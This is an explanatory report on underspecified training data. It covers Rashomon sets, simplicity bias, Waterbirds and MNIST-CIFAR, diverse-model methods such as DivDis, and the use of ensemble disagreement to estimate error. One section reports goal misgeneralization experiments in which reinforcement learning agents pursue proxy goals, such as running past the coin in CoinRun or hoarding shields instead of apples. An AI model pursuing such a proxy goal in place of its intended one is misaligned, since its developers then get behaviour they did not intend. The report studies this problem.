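# Training diverse models to list the hypotheses a dataset supports, and whether the list predicts what a model learns

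## Why can one set of training data support several goals?

A machine learning model learns its behavior from examples. To build an image classifier, a developer collects labeled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The examples rarely determine the behavior completely. Two networks can agree on every training picture, and so have the same training score, yet give opposite answers on kinds of pictures the training set lacks. Since about 2020, several research groups have developed methods that train a collection of models to fit the same data but disagree elsewhere, so that developers can see the alternatives before they deploy anything.

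*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one of these methods, DivDis, and illustrated the problem with cows and camels. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the ground both reach perfect accuracy. A labeled picture of a cow in a desert would distinguish the two, but the training set has none.

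### Shape and background

In a smaller version of the problem, each picture shows a circle or a square on a dark or a light background. The developer wants the model to output 1 for circles and 0 for squares, so shape is the intended feature. The training set happens to contain only circles on dark backgrounds and squares on light ones.

| Shape | Background | Training label | Output of the shape rule | Output of the background rule |
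|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square | Light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | Light | none | 1 | 0 |
| Square | Dark | none | 0 | 1 |

The training data contain no information about the last two rows. A larger sample or a held-out test set from the same source would not help, because it would contain the same two combinations and both rules would score 100% on it. Background is a proxy here, meaning a feature that coincides with the intended one in training but can differ from it later. It predicts every training label as well as shape does, so the two are completely correlated in the training set.

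Each rule in the table is a hypothesis, meaning a rule or goal that a model could have learned. A hypothesis is identified by its behavior on all relevant inputs, so two networks with different parameters but the same answers on those inputs count as one hypothesis. The table leaves out two of the four rules that fit the training data: output 1 only for a circle on a dark background, and output 1 for anything that is a circle or has a dark background. With a third binary feature that also matches the label, such as a thick or thin border, there are eight combinations, two of them labeled, and 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit. A fourth such feature brings the number to 16,384. Real photographs have far more than four features, so any usable list must leave out most of the rules that fit.

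### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similarly low average loss on fresh examples from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. A similar idea is the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a given class whose training loss is within a stated margin of the best.

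They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. For example, doctors sometimes draw with surgical ink around skin lesions that they judge cancerous. Since their judgment may rest on information that the photograph lacks, the most accurate classifier on such photographs has to use the ink. Every well-trained model will then share the same defect, and removing it lowers accuracy on data like the training data. In the shape-and-background case, the intended rule fits the data perfectly, so a model could learn it without losing accuracy, but nothing in the data favors it over the alternative.

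When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the one a model learns depends on chance and on the pipeline's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others. D'Amour and colleagues found that choices that left ordinary test scores unchanged, such as the random seed, altered how models performed on tests designed to probe particular behaviors. They saw this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

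### Simplicity bias

D'Amour and colleagues describe the predictor that an underspecified pipeline returns as "arbitrarily chosen", but on some datasets the choice is very regular. In this report, ordinary training means fitting one model to the data by gradient descent, with no term that rewards diversity (for classifiers, the literature calls this empirical risk minimization). In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple models. It is an inductive bias toward hypotheses that rely on easily learned features.

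To make "simple" precise, the researchers defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows, and they built artificial data in which each feature's complexity was known. A feature that puts one class on the left and the other on the right needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. They then tested which features a trained network used by scrambling them, which means replacing a feature's values with values from other randomly drawn examples so that it no longer predicts the label. One test used a single simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient for perfect accuracy. The network ranked the two classes just as well after all 249 complex features were scrambled, but no better than chance after the simple one was.

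The networks relied on the simple feature even when it allowed only 95% accuracy and every complex feature allowed 100%, and they scored about 95% on test data. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

The same paper introduced **MNIST-CIFAR**, an image dataset that later work on diverse models has used. Each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with automobiles, and the other pairs the digit one with trucks. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained four standard image architectures on it, and all four reached 100% accuracy from the digit alone. Scrambling the photographs did not change their outputs. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it could learn only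 from the photographs. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar reliance on the digits and finds that longer training does not remove it.

Lee and colleagues used MNIST-CIFAR to test diverse training. They chose the photograph as the intended feature and added target data, which are unlabeled inputs, usually from a different distribution than the training data, on which models can be trained to disagree. In their target data, digits and photographs are paired at random, so a model that uses only the digit is right half the time. Ordinary training on the completely correlated set produced accuracy no higher than 50%.

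It is less certain how far this carries over to natural images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one only for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody can count the straight pieces in "forest background" and "albatross" before training and compare them. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues hypothesize that misleading features in real data tend to be the simple ones, but their experiments do not establish this. A simple feature can also be the right one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which introduced the diversity method D-BAT, notes that complex features are better only to the extent that they explain both the training data and the new data.

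### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

**Waterbirds** poses the shape-and-background problem with more realistic images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. Each image is labelled waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species) or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes of these sets as 1,199 and 5,794 images.

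Sagawa and colleagues weight average accuracy by each group's share of the training set. Pictures whose background conflicts with the bird are rare there, so a model can rely on the background and still score well on average. The paper therefore also reports worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. A standard network, ResNet50, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, but it often misclassified new pictures like those 56.

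The 60.0% also depends on the training settings. When the researchers stopped the same ordinary training after one pass through the data instead of 300, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, it was 21.3%. Any claim about what "ordinary training" learns from Waterbirds should come with the training settings. Comparisons across papers also need some care because the dataset has more than one version. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on one version with corrected labels and another with an altered mix of species in the minority group.

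The original Waterbirds training set contains some evidence against the background rule, which Lee and colleagues removed in Waterbirds-CC (for complete correlation). Its training set has only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and its target data are the original validation images without labels. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 60.5% on average and 7.0% on the worst group, where random guessing would give 50%. Bird and background conflict in that group, and there are only two classes, so every wrong answer is the one the background rule gives. The network's answers in that group therefore matched the background about 93% of the time.

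### From rules to goals

In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of labels. A program called the agent observes an environment and acts in it, and training reinforces behavior that earns more reward. The agent learns a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, that can often be described by a goal. Pursuing any of several goals may earn the same reward throughout training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. This occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were optimizing something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random doesn't count, since it has lost its competence too. Under the paper's formal definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized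 if its reward is low and a goal-directed agent would be more likely than a policy without any goal to produce the path it took. Langosco, Koch and colleagues could calculate this in a small grid world, but it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the concept beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a model's behavior in a setting must amount to performing some task well, but the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. The model must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, so that the failure lies in the goal alone.

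The best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of each level and earns reward only by getting past obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on an agent called ACE that was built for this ambiguity, states that a reward for getting the coin and a reward for first reaching the right-hand end are equal on every training level. When Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, their agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The behavior recurred across random seeds.

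The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the example to distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. Placing the coin in a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

Each training level ends at a wall, so "go to the wall" fits the training data as well as "get the coin" or "go right" does. Langosco and colleagues tested this goal with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced different proxies in two parts of the same system.

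Such failures can occur even when the correlation is incomplete. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it any reward. The training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, as Waterbirds does with its 56 exceptions, but a policy that overvalued shields performed well enough that training did not eliminate it.

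### Listing, choosing and forecasting

A developer who knows that the data are ambiguous faces three tasks. One is to list the hypotheses that fit the data. Coverage measures whether this list contains the hypothesis in question. In the circles and squares example, a list of only the shape rule and the background rule covers the intended rule but misses the two combined rules.

Choosing the intended hypothesis from the list, called disambiguation, takes a few labels or a human judgment because it depends on what the developer wants. Labeling a circle on a light background as 1 eliminates the background rule and the rule that requires both a circle and a dark background. A second label, 0 for a square on a dark background, leaves only the shape rule.

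Forecasting means assigning each hypothesis a probability that ordinary training adopts it. Those two extra labels don't help with this, because they show which rule is correct, and a network trained without them may have adopted a different one. The evidence has to come from the architecture, the training procedure and how both interact with the data.

Discussions of ambiguous data can easily confuse the question of which function to believe with the question of which function a network will learn. Lee and colleagues argue that belief should spread across all the functions that fit the training data, since the data give no reason to prefer any one of them. That is sensible advice for someone who does not know which function is right, but it would fail as a forecast of ordinary training on their own Waterbirds-CC dataset, where the network strongly favored the background. Shah, Varma and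 colleagues attribute which function a network learns to inductive bias and to random effects such as the starting parameters, but they do not estimate how likely each function is. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favor proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that offer more frequent reward, and left to future experiments the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

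## How many different models can fit the same data equally well?

In the circles and squares example, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for the four inputs, and 2² = 4 of them agree with both training labels.

| Rule | Circle, dark (label 1) | Square, light (label 0) | Circle, light | Square, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle AND dark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
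| Circle OR dark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The set of rules that agree with every training label is usually called the version space. With n binary features and k distinct labeled inputs, it contains 2^(2ⁿ − k) rules if the model can represent every possible rule. The version space also depends on the class of models, and a more limited class may have a smaller one. A decision tree, for example, tests one feature at a time and outputs a label at the end of each branch. A tree with one test can express the shape rule or the background rule but neither combination of the two, while a tree with two tests can express all four.

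### Allowing a margin of error

Real labels contain noise, and often no model in the class fits all of them, so the version space is empty. Researchers therefore also admit models that come close to the best one. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline f₀, the model in a class F with the lowest training error, and collect every model whose error is at most ε higher:

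R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

Here L(f) is the share of training examples that f gets wrong, and this set is called the Rashomon set with margin ε. If the baseline makes no errors and ε is zero, it is the version space. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 compared equally accurate models to the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*, whose testimonies conflict. According to *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022), Breiman retrained a neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

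Papers define the margin differently. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) compares a model's expected loss over the whole population with that of a reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is. Lee and colleagues use no reference model and include every function whose loss is at most ε. A third definition, common in work on decision trees, sets the margin as a percentage of the best model's score.

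Marx and colleagues justify a margin above zero by pointing out that a model slightly worse than the baseline on the training data may do better in deployment, so a developer has no good reason to exclude it. But the same margin can admit far more models of one kind than another. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of how models explain actions in driving scenes, kept every model with at least 95% of the best model's validation performance. All 100 of its tree-based classifiers passed, but only 32 of its 116 graph neural networks did.

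*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures the size of the set by the Rashomon ratio, which is the set's volume divided by the volume of the whole hypothesis space. If we count rules instead of measuring volume, the ratio in the circles and squares example is 4/16, or one quarter. Adding two more binary features that match the label raises the number of fitting rules to 16,384 and the total number of rules to 65,536, so the ratio is still one quarter even though the list of alternatives has become unmanageable. For models with continuous parameters, Hsu and Calmon note that the volume can be computed in parameter space. A function that many parameter settings produce then takes up more of the volume, although it is still one hypothesis.

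### Counting models and counting hypotheses

The same problem arises with decision trees. A tree for the rule "circle AND dark" can test the shape first or the background first and give the same answers. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) rewrote near-optimal trees as logical formulas and reduced them to a minimal form, which is the same for any two trees that make the same predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset that records whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, the Rashomon set held about 12,785 trees but only about 2,135 different functions. On a survey about accepting shopping coupons, about 666 trees reduced to 55 functions. Since a hypothesis is a behavior, counting trees overstates the number of hypotheses by a factor of about six on COMPAS and twelve on the coupon survey.

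Lee and colleagues offer a definition that works for any kind of model. They treat two functions f and g as the same if f(x) = g(x) for every x in an unlabeled dataset D. This sorts the near-optimal functions into groups, and each group counts once. Functions can then be compared by their finite lists of answers on D instead of over all possible inputs. They add that the choice of D can also express which differences between functions matter most to the developer.

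The drawback is that functions differing only outside D are grouped together. Suppose D contains circles on light backgrounds but no squares on dark ones. The shape rule and the OR rule both output 1 on those circles, so they fall into one group, and the background rule and the AND rule fall into the other. A developer who picks the first group still doesn't know what the model will do with a square on a dark background.

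The definition can also be too fine. Two bird classifiers that disagree about one blurred photograph in D count as different, even if a developer would describe both as recognizing birds. With two classes, each picture added to D doubles the number of possible answer lists.

### Measuring disagreement

A count of models or functions does not show how many decisions depend on the choice among them. Marx and colleagues defined two measures for this, both relative to the baseline f₀:

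- Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in R(ε) contradicts f₀.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of examples on which any single model in R(ε) contradicts f₀.

Ambiguity can count conflicts with different rival models on different examples, whereas discrepancy counts only the conflicts with a single rival. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) explains that if a system withheld its prediction whenever models in the set conflicted, ambiguity would be the share of cases in which it did so.

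Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 points spread evenly over the four combinations of two binary features. A point is positive if exactly one feature is present, a pattern no linear classifier can fit. Four linear classifiers tie for the best score, and each gets a different group of 25 points wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But every point receives conflicting predictions from some pair, so ambiguity is 100%.

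They then computed both measures for linear classifiers on eight datasets about reoffending and court appearances. To measure ambiguity, they searched, for each person in the training data, for the most accurate classifier whose prediction for that person differed from the baseline's. If that classifier's error stayed within the margin, the person's prediction was ambiguous. On their version of COMPAS, with 5,380 people, the baseline had a training error of 32.7%. At a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The classifier that produced the 17% discrepancy had a training error of 33.6%, and its predictions differed from the baseline's for 15.1% of people in the test set. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at this margin ranged from 4% to 53%.

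Marx and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation and that any practitioner could use. They fitted 1,100 classifiers by logistic regression, a standard way to train linear models, varying the penalty on large coefficients. Among the competing models this produced, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The other conflicts came from equally accurate linear classifiers that logistic regression did not return under any of these settings.

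These figures come from data that the models fit poorly, and the measures behave differently when the fit is perfect. With two classes, two models can conflict on a training example only if one of them is wrong about it. Discrepancy therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2L(f₀) + ε. In the 100-point example this bound is 50%, which equals the observed value. In the circles and squares example the baseline makes no errors, so at zero margin both measures are zero on the training data. Over all four possible inputs, weighted equally, both measures are 50%, whichever of the four rules is the baseline. When the features are completely correlated, ambiguity and discrepancy therefore show the disagreement between the rules only on inputs that break the correlation.

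Both measures also ignore how confident the models are. Two models that give a class probabilities of 49% and 51% count as a conflict, although their outputs are nearly the same. Rashomon capacity, which Hsu and Calmon introduced, works with the probabilities themselves. For a single input x it is

m(x) = 2^C(x), with C(x) = max over P of min over q of E[ KL( f(x) ‖ q ) ]

In this formula, P is a weighting of the models in the Rashomon set, E is the average over models drawn with those weights, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another. The inner step finds the distribution q that is closest on average to the models' outputs. The outer step finds the weights that make this average divergence as large as possible. The result is 1 if all models output the same probabilities, and it equals the number of classes if, for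 each class, some model is certain of it.

The capacity is about 1.0002 for the pair at 49% and 51%, and about 1.44 for two models that give a class 10% and 90%. A circle on a light background would have a capacity of 2 if the four rules answered with certainty. Hsu and Calmon prove that reaching the full value for an input never requires more models than there are classes. The weights P are used only to find the widest spread, so they don't estimate how likely training is to produce each model.

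### A complete list for decision trees

A computer can list the entire Rashomon set for sparse decision trees, as Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) show in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. They score each tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for every leaf, the point where a branch ends in an answer. With ten binary features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many to test one at a time.

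The TreeFARMS program first finds the best tree and sets a threshold, for example 10% above its score. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each partial tree, it computes the lowest score any completion could reach, assuming the unfinished branches classify everything perfectly. If this score is over the threshold, the program discards the partial tree and all its extensions. Suppose the best tree scores 0.20, so the threshold is 0.22, and each leaf adds 0.01 to the score. A partial tree with five leaves that has already misclassified 18% of the data scores at least 0.23, so no extension of it can belong to the set. The program tightens this bound by also counting the unavoidable errors that occur when examples with identical features have different labels.

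On COMPAS, with a leaf penalty of 0.005 and a threshold 15% above the best score, Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees in the Rashomon set. They also compared TreeFARMS with standard methods that produce many trees, including random forests and a Bayesian sampler called BART. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in the Rashomon set in 46 seconds. In that time, BART found 488 distinct trees and the other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these standard methods scored too poorly to belong to the set, and the researchers needed the complete list to know how little of the set those methods had reached.

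TreeFARMS does not produce trees in order of quality, so a run that stops early may miss the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves this with a program that lists the best trees first. The program keeps a sorted list of solutions for each branch and combines the left and right lists only as far as needed. It is also up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

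### Samples for neural networks

Nobody has a comparable method for neural networks in general. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) call the exact set generally intractable and instead use what they term an empirical Rashomon set. They train the same architecture 100 times with different random choices and keep the networks whose accuracy is within ε of the best of the 100. This set can contain only networks that the training procedure reaches. They also measure ε from the best of those 100 networks, which may be less accurate than the best network the architecture allows.

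Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest sets of near-optimal networks, because accuracy then varied more from run to run. But the networks in these smaller sets often disagreed more about individual examples than those in the larger sets. The number of near-optimal networks is therefore a poor measure of how differently they behave.

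Other researchers look for alternative models by modifying a trained network. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists methods that transform the network's internal activations, apply dropout during prediction, or perturb the final layer. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) approximates the Rashomon set for a more restricted kind of network, an interpretable type of image classifier. It describes earlier algorithms for decision trees, additive models and risk scores as limited to two-class problems on tabular data.

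### Policies that behave identically

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) defines the Rashomon set differently for agents that act over many steps. The set contains policies that were trained on the same data and behave identically in a given environment but differ internally, for example in which inputs most influence their actions. It excludes a policy that earns almost as much reward by acting differently.

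One experiment used a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Researchers computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, each with a different random seed. Passengers appear in random places, so a few test drives could not establish that two policies behave alike. A program therefore followed each policy through every situation it could reach and recorded the probability of every outcome. The networks fell into ten groups, with identical behavior within each group. The 82 networks in the largest group were certain to finish all five jobs, while the other 18 could fail.

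Gross and colleagues then tested five of these 82 policies that differed internally on more jobs. With seven jobs, one policy still always finished, two finished with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.176, and the other two always failed. With nine jobs, all five always failed. The original environment corresponds to the dataset D in Lee and colleagues' definition, and it did not distinguish between policies that behave differently elsewhere. The experiment measured only whether the taxi finished its jobs, so it shows that the policies differed in competence but not that they had learned different goals.

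### Membership and frequency

Membership in a Rashomon set establishes only that a model meets the set's standard of fit. The four rules for circles and squares fit equally well, but ordinary training on Waterbirds-CC, which poses a similar choice, strongly favored the background. TreeFARMS can sample uniformly from its list of trees to show how common a feature is among good trees, but a standard tree-fitting algorithm may never return most of those trees.

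We also can't infer how often training produces a function from the number of models that share it. A function that a hundred trees can express appears a hundred times in the list, whether or not any training algorithm tends to find it. The 82 taxi policies are different because each came from a separate training run, so they are evidence about how often that network and procedure produce that behavior. Any probabilities over the members of a Rashomon set would need this kind of evidence about training.

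## Does retraining with new random seeds reveal the alternatives?

The simplest way to look for other models that fit the data is to repeat ordinary training with the same data and architecture but a new random seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The resulting group of networks is a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) to get more trustworthy confidence estimates, with five networks as the default.

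Each network trains independently on the full dataset. An older technique, bagging, instead trains each model on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. To make a prediction, the ensemble averages its members' class probabilities. On ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, the error rate was 22.2% for a single network, 19.1% for an ensemble of five, and 18.7% for an ensemble of ten.

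### What disagreement measures

For an input x, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define the disagreement among M networks as

D(x) = Σₘ KL( pₘ(x) ‖ p̄(x) )

Here pₘ(x) is the list of class probabilities from network m, p̄(x) is the average of these lists, and KL is the divergence used in Rashomon capacity. D measures disagreement between the networks and excludes any uncertainty they share. Suppose five networks trained on the circles and squares receive a circle on a light background. If three output 1 with certainty and two output 0 with certainty, D is about 4.85 bits. If all five output 0 with certainty, D is zero. D is also zero if all five give each answer a probability of 50%, even though the averaged prediction is then slightly less certain than when the networks split three to two.

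Deep ensembles often become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then gave them pictures of letters. The averaged predictions became more spread out as the ensemble grew. But the networks agreed most, on a wrong answer, when shown the letter I, because it looks like the digit 1.

### Why every run can adopt the same proxy

Each training run draws one model from the distribution of models the procedure can produce, and new seeds give more draws without changing that distribution. If the procedure is strongly biased toward the background rule, nearly every draw will be a background classifier. *Agree to Disagree* describes how simplicity bias limits the diversity of the models that training samples, and Lee and colleagues expect ensembles to fail on ambiguous data for the same reason.

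A small ensemble can also miss rules that few runs learn. If one run in a hundred learns the shape rule, an ensemble of five has a 95% chance of containing no shape classifier, and a developer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If five runs all learn the background rule, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only alternatives that more than 45% of runs would learn. If a hundred runs all learned the background rule, that limit would fall to 3%.

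When many runs agree, that is good evidence of what the same procedure will produce next time, but it reveals very little about which other rules fit the data. If even two runs fit the training data equally well but disagree on a new kind of input, the data and the procedure together do not determine how a model behaves on it. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in test results that varied with the random seed.

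Lee and colleagues compared independently trained networks with DivDis, which trains several heads on one network and rewards them for making statistically independent predictions on the target data. Their first comparison used an artificial two-class task with three input features. For each trained function, they computed the correlation between each feature and the output, then rescaled the three correlations to sum to one. The independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three features, while the DivDis heads spread out toward rules that rely mostly on a single feature.

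The researchers conclude that random seeds do not provide enough diversity to cover the functions that fit the data. This is right if the aim is to list the alternatives. But the independent networks better predicted the result of ordinary training on this task, because they showed the mixture that it learns. The single-feature rules that DivDis found were available in the data, but the ordinary runs did not learn them. The experiment also shows that a shared inductive bias need not lead to a single simple feature, since here it led every run to the same mixture.

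The second comparison used the completely correlated dataset Waterbirds-CC. Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks with different seeds. Averaging their predictions gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and choosing the better network with labels from the target data gave 36.0%. Choosing the better of DivDis's two heads in the same way gave 82.4%.

Choosing between the two ordinary networks added only 1.2 percentage points to the average, which is within the reported uncertainty of the two figures, evidently because neither network was a good bird classifier. The comparison favors DivDis in one respect, because its heads, unlike the ordinary networks, trained on unlabeled target images that include birds on the "wrong" background. It also covers only two ordinary networks at a time, so it cannot show whether a hundred runs would produce a bird classifier.

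The ensemble's 34.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 7.0% that the same paper reports for a single ordinary network on this dataset. With two classes, the average of two networks' predictions can be right only where at least one network is right, so two networks that each score 7% on the same group could reach at most 14% together. The two experiments probably used different training settings, which also strongly affected worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds.

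### Estimating error from disagreement

An ensemble's disagreements have practical uses even when they don't reveal all the alternatives. For example, query by committee uses them to choose which examples a person should label. A program trains several models and requests labels for the inputs on which they disagree most. This reduces the number of labels needed if the models represent different hypotheses. But if every model classifies by background, they all agree on a circle on a light background, so the program has no reason to request the label that would expose the problem.

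Disagreement between retrained networks can also be used to estimate their error without labeled test data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data, changing only the random seed, and counted how often the two gave different answers on unlabeled test images. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of the images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them, but the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so 10% disagreement meant an error of roughly 10% to 13%. This held on three image datasets, including a version of one with only 2,000 training examples, where the error was far higher.

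Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. With two classes, the reason is easy to see. Take all the inputs on which a share q of training runs would output 1. Two randomly chosen runs give different answers on such an input with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the runs are calibrated, then among inputs for which a share q of runs output 1, the correct label is 1 for a share q. A random run therefore disagrees with the label as often as it disagrees with another random run, with probability 2q(1 − q). If 90% of runs output 1, both rates are 18%.

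This condition fails when every run learns the same proxy. If every run follows the background, all of them output 0 for a circle on a light background. Then q is zero there, and calibration would require the label to be 0, but the label is 1. Over all four combinations of shape and background, weighted equally, the disagreement rate is 0% and the error rate is 50%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. The disagreement rate is reliable only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking calibration requires the labels the method was meant to avoid needing. They also found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, even on data like the training data. High disagreement is still a useful warning, but the error rate it implies may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues added the point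 about circularity to the final version of their paper.

Their own tests on new kinds of data gave mixed results. They used PACS, a dataset with the same seven classes in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and trained networks on one style before testing them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when the style changed from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. Nobody could have identified those three exceptions from the disagreement rate alone.

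Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that comes with a partial check. They took many networks with different architectures and measured how often each pair agreed on familiar data and on shifted data. On many datasets, the pairs fall close to a straight line once both axes have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The accuracies of the individual networks fall on nearly the same line:

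Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

The slope a and the intercept b can be estimated from agreement alone, which needs no labels. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 photograph dataset, agreement gave a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. With these values, the formula predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new test set for a network with 95% accuracy on the original. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

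A refined version of the method gave accuracy estimates that were off by 1.1 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 6.0 points for an estimate that equates disagreement with error. If the pairs do not fall on a line, the developer knows that the estimate is doubtful. This happened on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, where the estimates were off by 5.5 points on average. But the estimates can be off even when the pairs lie almost perfectly on a line, as they did on CIFAR-10.2, another new test set, where the average gap was 3.9 points.

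Variation among ordinary networks on Camelyon17 also shows that data from familiar hospitals did not settle how to classify images from a new one. Networks with the same accuracy on the familiar hospitals had very different accuracies on the new one. Some of that variation may come from different architectures rather than seeds.

The check fails when all the networks rely on the same proxy. If they all classify images by background, they agree as often on shifted data as on familiar data, so the agreement line predicts no loss of accuracy, however many shifted images contradict the proxy. The main experiments of Baek and colleagues used re-collected test sets, artificial fog and snow, and changes of place or hospital, none of which was designed to contain a completely correlated proxy.

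### Training a critic to disagree

Instead of waiting for ordinary runs to conflict, a developer can search for a conflict directly. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start with a trained classifier h and train a second one, the critic c, to agree with h on the training distribution S and contradict it on the target distribution T. They measure success by the disagreement discrepancy:

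Δ(h, c) = disagreement on T − disagreement on S

Computing this measure involves searching for one strong rival, as does computing the discrepancy of Marx and colleagues, which uses only one dataset. An ensemble includes such a rival only by chance.

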